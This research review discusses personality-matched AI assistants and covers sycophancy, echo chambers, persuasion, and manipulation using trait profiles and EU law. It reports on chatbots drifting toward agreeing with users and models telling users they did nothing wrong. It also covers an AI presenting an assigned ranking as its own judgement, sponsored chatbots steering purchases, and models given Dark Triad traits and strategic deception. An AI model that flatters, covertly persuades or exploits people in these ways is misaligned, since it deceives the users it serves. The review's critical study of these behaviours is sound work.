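Agreeing too readily and mentioning few alternatives are separate problems, and an assistant may have only one of them. In experiments by Matz and colleagues, personalised agents chose a narrower range of pages, films and books, which is some evidence that personalisation reduces variety. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research finding that people who use search systems built on language models can end up with a narrower selection of information and more polarised opinions, even when the underlying model is designed to be neutral. That narrowing comes from the back-and-forth of the conversation, so it can happen without a user profile.

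*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) tested how a conversation affects opinions on both sides. The researchers asked 266 people for their views on a controversial question, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some then read a fixed statement against their view. Others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side.

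For half of the debaters, the model also received personal information, including their age and occupation, a one-sentence self-description, two psychological traits (openness to change and the need for clear answers), and their opinion on the question with their reasons for it. The table shows the average shift in opinion on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Group | People's shift | Model's shift |
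|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots shifted more than the people did, usually from firm opposition toward a neutral position. The people who debated a chatbot did not shift detectably more than those who read a statement. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides, but the evidence is weak. Given the spread within each group, a difference as large as the one between the two chatbots would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the difference between the two groups of people could easily be due to chance.

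The chatbots' shift is the important result for the echo-chamber argument. A chatbot that starts out as an opponent ends up closer to a sympathetic listener, even though the developers told it to keep arguing. People underestimated how much the gap in opinion had closed, and they rated the two chatbots as about equally sycophantic.

But the experiment didn't find that people became more entrenched. The measure ignores the direction of change, so it can't distinguish people who hardened their views from people who softened them. Six people in the personalised group swapped sides with the chatbot, compared with one in the standard group. These numbers are too small to rely on, but they are slight evidence against an echo chamber.

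Two findings that *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises also have contrasting implications. In one, users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving them toward false beliefs, or toward actions at odds with their values, than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. A developer who relied on user ratings might therefore miss the problem or make it worse. In the other, people were less resistant to opposing views when they came from a chatbot, which they saw as less biased than a human and less intent on persuading them. Users might therefore be more willing to consider alternatives raised by an assistant than those raised by Ruth's brother-in-law.

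The clearest evidence of a self-reinforcing loop comes from extreme cases. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) ran 300 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with varying degrees of paranoia. The more paranoid a message from either side was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from people whose conversations had become delusional, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but a good fit doesn't prove causation. Neither study matched a chatbot to anyone's traits, and the second covered only conversations that had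 already become delusional. The two studies make the PAPI researchers' concern about vulnerable users more credible, but they don't show that a personality match would add to the danger.

### Moving toward the assistant's personality

An assistant might also change how people see themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 American adults rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. They then talked to GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. The researchers left GPT-4o's personality at its default and measured it by having the model fill in the same scale 100 times and averaging the results.

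Half of the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal questions, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. To see whether people's self-ratings moved toward the model's, the researchers added up the differences across the 20 traits:

distance = Σᵢ | *s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ |

Here *s*ᵢ is the person's rating of themselves on trait *i*, and *a*ᵢ is GPT-4o's rating of itself, both from 0 to 1. In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 percentage points per trait to about 19. In the impersonal group, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, a change that was not significant. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.026).

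How large the effect looks depends on the comparison. Across all 92 people, the average movement toward GPT-4o was about half the standard deviation of those movements (*d* = 0.51), which sounds like a medium effect. Compared with how much people varied in their initial distance from GPT-4o, the change in the personal group was small (*d* = 0.22). A shift of under two percentage points per trait is a slight change in how people see themselves, and 72% of the personal group said they hadn't noticed any change.

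The experiment also can't show that GPT-4o's personality caused the shift, because everyone talked to the same model. If GPT-4o describes itself as cheerful and kind, people who felt better about themselves after talking about their hopes would move toward its ratings even if its personality had no effect on them. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with different AI personalities, which would help test this. If people who talked to a gloomy assistant came to see themselves as gloomier, mood alone would be a less likely explanation, though a gloomy conversation could also lower their mood.

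Participants in the personal group also became more like one another. The average distance between two of them fell by about 5%, as one would expect if everyone moved toward the same point. The researchers worry that an assistant used by millions of people could make their views of themselves more alike.

Nobody in the experiment had a matched assistant, so its effects can only be inferred. If people do drift toward an assistant's personality, one that matched Ruth exactly would leave her as she is. Matching would therefore avoid making everyone alike, which is an advantage, but it would also remove any pull on Ruth toward a calmer view of herself.

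In the personal group, people closed about 8.5% of their distance from GPT-4o. For a rough calculation, suppose Ruth sees her own neuroticism as one standard deviation above average, and her view shifts by the same fraction. After talking to a calm assistant one standard deviation below average, she would see herself at 0.83 standard deviations above average. After talking to an assistant that matched her, she would still be at 1. If the match exaggerated her anxiety and put the assistant at 1.5, as a vivid written description of her might, she would move up to 1.04.

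These changes are tiny unless they accumulate, and they rest on the assumption that people shift more when the assistant differs more from them. Li and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. They measured only one conversation per person, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, but the correlation was only 0.25.

An experiment on values suggests that such changes can fade quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to make recommendations. The rest read a fixed list of considerations. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones (*d* between 0.37 and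 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

The models in that study had no information about the users' traits, and all three moved people in much the same direction. Ordinary assistants therefore have their own influence, and a matched assistant should be compared with them rather than with a hypothetical neutral one. The researchers had also told the models not to promote any values, so an assistant may affect what people think is important even when its developer doesn't intend it to.

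Li and colleagues suggest that a companion or educational assistant could express positive traits that the user already has, to help them build an accurate and positive view of themselves. Ruth's assistant would share her orderliness but not her anxiety, whereas PAPI's measure of personality alignment would count leaving out the anxiety as an error. The researchers say the idea needs long-term testing first, and warn that someone could misuse the effect by giving an assistant traits such as anxiety or submissiveness. Faithfully matching an anxious user would give the assistant one of those traits even if no one intended harm.

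### Weakening the match or adding other views

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* proposes two remedies for echo chambers. The first is to monitor conversations and weaken the personality match when the conversations seem harmful. With PAS, this could mean lowering α, the strength of the steering. If Ruth spent an evening asking about increasingly unlikely air disasters, a monitoring program would detect the pattern and lower α, and her assistant would go back to answering like the unmodified model.

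Parts of such a system exist. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label whether each message in a debate showed a change of position, and human reviewers accepted about 90% of its labels. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing an assistant's reply with the one the same model gives without context, since a large difference could mean that personalisation has changed the advice. Neither group used its method to correct an assistant during a conversation.

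Detecting harm is harder than detecting a change of position. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Only about one flagged conversation in 56 would be harmful. That might be acceptable, because a false alarm only makes the assistant's personality match the user's less closely. But an anxious person who asks many questions about a real medical risk might see their assistant's manner keep changing for no apparent reason.

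Lowering α also removes only the effect of the steering. The earlier conversation stays in the model's context, and conversations with a user increased inappropriate agreement even without a profile. The unmodified model isn't a safe fallback either, because the five models Jain and colleagues tested told between 30% and 73% of users that they had done nothing wrong, even before receiving any information about those users.

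A simpler version is to leave the profile out when it isn't needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting user profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Their results give this some support, since agreement was lower when the profile was absent or separated from the question by a long stretch of text. A real assistant would still have to recognise which questions call for disagreement, and it wouldn't have the labels that showed the experiment's grader whether each claim was valid.

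The second remedy in the PAPI paper is to score replies for both their match to the user and the diversity of their content. The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would be

score = (1 − λ) × match + λ × diversity

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much diversity counts. The assistant would draft several replies and send the one with the highest score. At λ = 0 it would always choose the reply most like Ruth, and raising λ would favour replies that included views she hadn't considered.

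This suits questions on which reasonable people differ. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that, when giving personal advice, a model asked "Was I in the wrong?" could explain the case for both answers. By their measure, such a reply wouldn't be sycophantic, because it suggests that the user may have done something wrong.

Diversity is a poor guide when one answer is correct. If Ruth asks whether her connection meets the airport's minimum time, a reply that gives her the figure is better than one that presents both sides. A diversity score could also reward a reply for including a false claim. The developer would need to set λ by the type of question, which again requires recognising when the user needs correcting. Users may also give lower ratings to replies that challenge them, so training the assistant on ratings could reduce the diversity that the score was meant to encourage.

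Zhu and colleagues leave testing both remedies to future work, and none of the later experiments described here tried either one in a personality-matched assistant. A trial could compare a full match, a match with each remedy and an unmodified model over several weeks. It should measure how often the assistant corrects mistakes and whether people's opinions and self-ratings become more extreme. For now, the evidence is stronger for choosing a model less prone to inappropriate agreement than for either remedy, since a user profile raised such agreement by over 20 points in one model and hardly at all in another.

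## Persuasion and manipulation with a trait profile

An assistant can agree with Ruth too readily without anyone intending it, but someone could also use her trait profile to try to change her mind or sell her something. Suppose an airline pays the assistant's developer a commission on flexible tickets, which cost €60 extra and let passengers take a later flight if they miss a connection.

The assistant could tailor its message to a trait. It might tell Ruth, who is orderly, that the ticket would keep her plans intact, and tell an outgoing neighbour that he could stay an extra evening with friends. It could also gain trust by resembling each user, making everyone the same pitch but in their own manner, so that Ruth hears it as advice from someone like her. Or it could target a weakness, for example by waiting until eleven at night, when Ruth has just asked about turbulence, to mention how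 many passengers miss connections at her airport.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a matter. This definition covers all three approaches, as well as honest argument. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that gets around a person's judgement, by hiding how it works or exploiting a weakness, so that they make a choice they would reject if they understood what led them to it.

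By this definition, telling an orderly person that a ticket protects her plans is ordinary persuasion if that is true. The late-night pitch is manipulation even if the ticket is a good buy, because it depends on catching Ruth when she is frightened. Resemblance is harder to classify, because an assistant's manner that Ruth chose herself doesn't deceive her, but she may not realise that it also helps to sell tickets.

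### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence on tailored messages comes from the Facebook ad campaigns in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers couldn't give millions of people a personality test, so they targeted people by the pages they had liked. In an existing database, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers used such pages to choose audiences for a beauty retailer's ads, designing some for introverts and others for extraverts. These ads reached 3.1 million women. A second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,000 people with high or low openness.

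The table shows purchases (for the retailer) or installs (for the app) per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| High openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching beauty ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. Purchases were rare, so this amounts to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. For the app, the whole benefit came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad, though that difference was not significant.

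Neither campaign included a generic ad, so the mismatched ads may simply have put people off. A third campaign, for a puzzle game whose usual audience was introverted, did include one. The company's standard ad promised "intense action", and the researchers' version offered a way to wind down after a hard day. The share of people who installed the game was 0.32% with the standard ad and 0.37% with the researchers' version, or one more install for every 2,000 people reached.

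Eckles, Gordon and Johnson criticised the experiments in a 2018 letter to the journal, because Facebook's software, not chance, decided which members of each audience saw which ad. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that advertising platforms pick different users for different ads based on the ads' content, so a researcher can't separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the platform's choice. Suppose Facebook showed the quiet ad mostly to introverted women who often shop online, and the lively ad mostly to introverted women who like party photos. The quiet ad would then sell more even if its wording had no effect.

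The crossword campaign's ads were delivered unevenly. In the low-openness audience, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926. The experiments are good evidence that matched campaigns can sell more, but much weaker evidence that matching a message to someone's personality changes their mind.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made bolder claims for the same idea. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. A researcher's personality-quiz app had collected Facebook data from its users and their friends, as many as 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The company obtained this data without most of those people's knowledge and used it to model voters' personalities. It also worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It closed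 in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

Investigators established that the company had misused personal data, but nobody has shown that its personality targeting changed votes. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say the company's claims were most likely exaggerated. They also write that it was involved in the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, but the UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that its work on the referendum had not gone beyond some initial enquiries.

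### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate ad for every kind of person used to take a lot of work. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write them from one-line instructions, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". In their first experiments, people compared an ad written for one end of a trait with an ad written for the other end. In the larger of these, with 471 people, participants' trait scores predicted which ad they preferred for extraversion (standardised coefficient 0.29), conscientiousness (0.20) and openness (0.16), but not for agreeableness (0.00). Across all their experiments, which also covered political ideology and moral values, matching the message to the person had a significant effect in 20 of 33 tests.

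The last experiment tested whether tailored ads beat a generic one, which a preference between two tailored ads can't show. It used 297 people whose traits the researchers had measured months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. People rated the tailored Rome ad 0.24 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.16) and said they would pay $58 more for the trip (*d* = 0.19). For the sneakers, the advantages were 0.11 points and $1.85, and neither was significant. Nobody spent any money, and people often say they would pay more than they do.

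Simchon and colleagues tested political ads matched on openness alone. They took ten real Facebook ads and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. More than 1,200 people in the UK then rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the fit between person *i* and ad *j* as

mismatch = | *z*(openness of person *i*) − *z*(openness of ad *j*) |

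where *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Each additional unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit high or low openness, the drop was only 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which was not significant.

These effects are tiny, but Simchon and colleagues argue that they matter at scale. They calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. Someone can find an ad persuasive and still vote as before, so this is not an estimate of changed votes. The experiments also had no generic version of each ad, so they don't show how much more persuasive a matched ad is than a generic one.

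*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with generic ones, but tailored them to demographics and politics, not traits. GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues, including digital privacy and sanctions on China, and used up to nine facts about the reader to tailor them. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points on average and the generic ones by 6.20, but the difference was not significant. Using nine facts was no better than using one. On China, the tailored messages were clearly less persuasive, moving opinions by 7.29 points against 11.94 for the generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put people off.

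*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected to conclusions people might draw from such results. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that tailoring a message to a characteristic shouldn't help if the person gives that characteristic little weight, so traits and moral values should work better than demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their own experiment didn't rule out an advantage from other kinds of personalisation.

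*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals personalised for someone else consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. An advertiser who guesses Ruth's traits from her everyday chats will often guess wrong, so a generic message may be safer.

### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer objections and keep adjusting its argument, which might make personal information more useful. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

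Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not significant. These figures suggest that the information alone raised the odds for GPT-4 by about 49% (1.81/1.22), a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Human debaters gained nothing from the same information. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and participants argued for an assigned side, which may not have been their own.

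Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. To personalise the conversations, they gave the models each person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine demographic and political facts about the person. Personalising added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

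Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.60 points, 2.29 more than models told only to be persuasive. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values made them less persuasive, although they had no test results showing what those values were. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per turn, which left little room for facts and may partly explain why personal information mattered more in their debates.

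Newer work also suggests that AI persuades through the amount of information it supplies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models told to supply information shifted political opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it. The AI's lead over people was significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. A persuader using such a model may gain little from finding out which group someone belongs to.

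None of these experiments matched the AI's manner to the user's personality. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did this in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, and tested it separately from tailored arguments. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and no ranking was clearly best. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, without regard to the participant's, and the AI presented it as its own judgement.

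For half of the participants, the AI adapted its style to their Big Five profile, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. Independently, for half of all participants, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, including their job, age, income and household. The researchers measured disagreement between a person's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places apart the two put each company, which gives a total of 0, 2 or 4. Movement toward the AI is how much this total fell.

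| Version of the AI | Changed their ranking | Average movement toward the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Style matched to traits | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| Style not matched | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Arguments tied to the person | 59.2% | 1.48 |
| Arguments not tied to the person | 35.0% | 0.98 |

Matching the style didn't move people toward the AI's ranking or make them like or trust the AI more. It seemed to make them more likely to change their own ranking, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. By contrast, Castiello and colleagues found that people felt closer to a model with their own personality. The match in this experiment may have been too subtle. People who received the matched style rated the AI's fit with their own style at 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for people who didn't.

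Tailored arguments roughly doubled the odds that people moved further toward the AI's ranking. Some of this tailoring could be good advice, since a young investor can wait longer for a return than someone about to retire. But the AI used people's circumstances to support whichever ranking it had been assigned, so the tailoring was mostly rhetoric. People who received tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they rated the AI no more trustworthy or correct than other people did.

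This experiment tailored arguments to circumstances and values, and tone to traits. It didn't test arguments chosen to suit someone's Big Five profile, such as stressing security to an anxious investor. Jiang and colleagues included two psychological traits in the information they gave their debating chatbot, but it wasn't detectably more persuasive than the standard one.

### Targeting a weakness

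Exploiting anxiety is the most worrying use of a trait profile, and researchers have tested it least. Matz and colleagues left neuroticism out of their 2024 experiments because they expected calm messages to appeal to anxious and calm people alike. That seems reasonable for an iPhone ad, but a manipulator might try to frighten anxious people. The experiments on ads and debates didn't test this, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a realistic test.

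Such a manipulator would also need to choose a moment that suits the person's temporary state. Simchon and colleagues cite reports that Facebook had technology to detect when teenagers felt "worthless" and "insecure", though the company apparently never made it available to advertisers.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to people's bodily signals. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with the chatbot, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations and 26% of the others.

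The comparison conversations lacked both the instructions and the signals, so a chatbot told to choose its tone carefully might have done as well without sensors. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which may have made it sound more certain. The study is too small to settle much, but it suggests that a manipulator might learn more from how Ruth feels tonight than from a questionnaire she filled in last year. The manipulator could still use her neuroticism score to identify her as someone worth watching for the right moment.

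### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

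In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, though these do not bind the courts. According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide, while manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. Their examples of manipulative techniques include tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities, to the point of causing significant harm.

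An ad that sells Rome's nightlife to an extravert would therefore be legal, and so would matching the assistant's manner to Ruth's traits if she chose that herself. The late-night pitch for a flexible ticket could count as a manipulative technique, but losing €60 is hardly significant harm. If the assistant used the same technique to sell her one policy after another until she couldn't pay her rent, the ban could well apply. Under the act, harm can build up over time, so regulators wouldn't have to judge each sale alone.

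The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits trait profiles badly because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. A high neuroticism score is none of these, although a lasting anxiety disorder might be a disability. The guidelines also exclude loneliness from this ban, since anyone can be lonely, but say that the ban on manipulative techniques may cover exploiting it. The same reasoning would probably apply to Ruth's anxiety.

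A company can break either ban without intending harm, because the act covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. The guidelines add that a system may have learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems and didn't change these two bans. Since August 2026, the act has also required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require them to explain how the AI is trying to influence people.

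Other EU laws cover some of the gaps. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans unfair practices that distort consumers' buying decisions, whether or not they cause significant harm. It gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", and credulity is closer to a personality trait than anything in the AI Act's list. Since October 2025, another regulation has restricted the targeting of online political ads. A campaign would need Ruth's explicit consent to use her questionnaire answers for political advertising, and it couldn't use the item about how she votes to profile her.

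### Who controls the profile

An advertiser, the company that runs Ruth's assistant, or Ruth herself could control the same file of her trait scores. If Ruth controls it, she knows it exists, can correct it or switch it off, and decides what the assistant uses it for. An advertiser builds its profile of her from pages she liked or things she typed and uses it to sell her something, and she sees only the ad. The company may fall between these two cases, because it can collect a profile to adjust the assistant's tone and later use it to earn commissions.

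Telling people about the targeting doesn't reliably protect them. In the 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues, ads tailored to people's traits worked about as well when the researchers disclosed that an AI had written them for particular personalities as when they didn't. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political ads matched to personality kept a persuasive advantage even with pop-up warnings.

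The seller's aim can matter more than the profile. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among five books, one of which was sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored book, 61% chose it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An explicit sponsorship label only reduced this to 56%. If Ruth's assistant earns commissions, her control over its personality settings won't stop it from steering her.

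Rahman and colleagues recommend that assistants show users what the AI is trying to achieve and how it uses their information, and let them control the personalisation. Wei and colleagues want users of sensing devices to have a mode that actually works without the signals. For a trait profile, a developer could let the scores affect only the assistant's tone and have a separate process, without access to the scores, choose the recommendation and the arguments for it. In the stock-ranking experiment, matching the tone alone did not detectably move participants further toward the AI's recommendation. If Ruth asked about flexible tickets, she would get the same facts as her calm neighbour, in a tone she had chosen.

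## Matching a user's personality versus serving the user's interests

An assistant could closely resemble Ruth, never try to sell her anything, and still do her little good. Her trait profile describes what she is like, and what she types and clicks shows what she chooses at the moment. Neither may show what she would endorse if she knew more or had longer to think. Even after careful thought, she can be wrong about what is good for her.

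Matching a user's personality becomes a problem when the user's traits, choices, considered views and welfare call for different replies. Most requests don't raise this problem. Someone who asks for a soup recipe probably wants soup, would still approve of that choice tomorrow, and is no worse off for eating it.

### Where traits and interests separate

Suppose a student named Ben scores low on conscientiousness and has an essay due on Friday. An assistant with his traits would offer loose suggestions in no particular order. It might also make slightly more mistakes, as Llama-3-8B did when Zhu and colleagues steered it toward low conscientiousness. But Ben wants a plan with a deadline for each part, because he knows he won't make one himself.

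On Thursday night Ben asks the assistant to write the essay for him. If he thought about it, he would say he took the course to learn to write, so his request conflicts with his considered view. Considered views can also be mistaken. Ben may sincerely believe he works best on four hours' sleep. He would fully approve of a plan built around this belief, but it would leave him exhausted.

Ruth is anxious and wants calm. An assistant that compensated for her neuroticism, as PACIFIC's rule assumes people want, would suit her wishes better than one that shared her worry. Suppose that on the night before her flight she asks seven times whether 50 minutes is enough for her connection, and each answer calms her for ten minutes. She then wants an eighth answer, but a week later she might say she would rather have had one clear answer and a reminder that nothing had changed since. Which is better for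 her depends on how her anxiety responds to repeated reassurance, and her trait score doesn't show that. If she is likely to miss the connection, even a calm assistant should tell her so.

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) define personalised alignment as adapting a model's output to an individual user. They explicitly do not assume that users would, on reflection, endorse the result as being in their best interest. They are especially cautious about systems that infer what people want from their behaviour without asking them.

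### When a good match harms someone else

Suppose a landlord who scores high on Machiavellianism and psychopathy asks his assistant for a letter that will get an elderly tenant to leave before her lease ends. An assistant that shared his traits would look for her weak points and might suggest mentioning that the heating repairs could take all winter. The landlord chooses this letter, might endorse it on reflection, and could make money from it. The objection is that the tenant loses her home, which an assistant considering only the landlord's interests would miss.

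The Aligned Score in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* is as good for a model that reproduces a callous person's answers as for one that reproduces a kind person's, so reducing the error on psychopathy counts as progress. This is reasonable for a measure of accuracy, but a developer needs more than the score to decide whether to release the model.

Research suggests that training a personality into a model could affect more than its questionnaire answers. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow data to give them Dark Triad traits. The models also came to handle empathy, moral reasoning and strategic deception more like people with those traits. Psychopathy scores changed the most.

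*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) instead strengthened features in Llama-3.3-70B associated with the traits, and found that exploitation could be separated from deception. A safety test that checks only for lies might therefore pass the letter to the tenant, because the heating repairs really could take all winter. The study also describes people with high Dark Triad scores as typically understanding what others feel without sharing the feeling. A language model that is good at reading people could give that understanding to a landlord who lacks it.

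Neither study matched a model to a real user. PAS matched narcissism and psychopathy poorly, but GPT-4o matched them much better when its prompt included people's actual answers, so developers can't assume that a model will match these traits poorly.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits on personalisation, where no level can override the ones above it. The law forbids some content whoever asks for it, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, which will differ between companies. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style. The researchers mention John Stuart Mill's harm principle as one possible justification for such limits. It would let people personalise as they like as long as they don't harm others. Some ways of pressing a tenant to leave are illegal, but the letter about the heating might not be, so the company could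 have to decide whether to allow it.

A company could leave the Dark Triad traits out when it matches an assistant's personality to a user's. Users would lose little, since anyone who likes a blunt assistant can ask for one. But treating a high score as a sign of bad intent would be a mistake. The landlord also needs help with spreadsheets and should get the same help as everyone else. Screening by score would mainly catch people who answered honestly, because a calculating person has every reason to lie. Kind people also sometimes ask for cruel letters. A rule against helping to frighten a tenant works better if it applies to the request, regardless of who makes it.

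### Which pairings produced better work

For some tasks, the quality of the finished work partly measures how well an assistant serves its user. The strongest test so far is Ju and Aral's (2025) *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*. In it, 1,258 American adults completed a ten-item Big Five inventory, then each spent 40 minutes working with a GPT-4o agent to make online advertisements for a real think tank's annual report.

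The agent saw the same workspace as the person and could send messages, edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one. Only the person could submit an ad. The researchers used P² prompts to make each agent high or low on each of the five traits, choosing the level of each trait separately at random. The pairs made 7,266 ads. Another 1,168 people then rated the ads from 1 to 7 on their text, their image and how likely the rater was to click.

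Five human traits and five agent traits gave 25 pairings to test. The table lists the effects that were significant after correction for multiple tests. "Clicks" means the raters' own estimate of whether they would click.

| People high in | Did better with agents high in | Did worse with agents high in |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion (text) | Conscientiousness (text, image, clicks) |
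| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness, openness (text and images) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Openness | Conscientiousness (text) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Agreeableness | | Extraversion (text), openness (image) |
| Neuroticism | | Conscientiousness (clicks) |

Resemblance between person and agent helped for extraversion and conscientiousness but not for the other three traits. The largest effects on overall quality were all harmful: it was 0.39 standard deviations lower for extraverted people with conscientious agents, 0.29 lower for conscientious people with agreeable agents, and 0.26 lower for neurotic people with conscientious agents. Ruth is both anxious and orderly, so the results conflict on whether she should work with a conscientious agent.

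These figures need careful reading. In simplified form, the statistical model is

quality = effects of each trait alone + β × (person's trait score) × (agent's trait)

where the person's score runs from 0 to 1 and the agent's trait is 0 (low) or 1 (high). The coefficient β therefore compares the most extraverted person the inventory can record with the least extraverted. The 0.39 is the difference between those two people in how much a conscientious agent, compared with a careless one, changes the quality of their ads. It amounts to nearly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the difference would be only about 0.1 standard deviations.

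A positive β also doesn't prove that a pairing beats the alternative. Conscientious agents lowered text quality on average, so conscientious people may have gained from them or may only have lost less than others. The result for extraverted agents is easier to interpret, because they raised text quality on average and helped extraverted people most. But introverts may also have written better text with an extraverted agent, in which case matching would have been the wrong choice for them.

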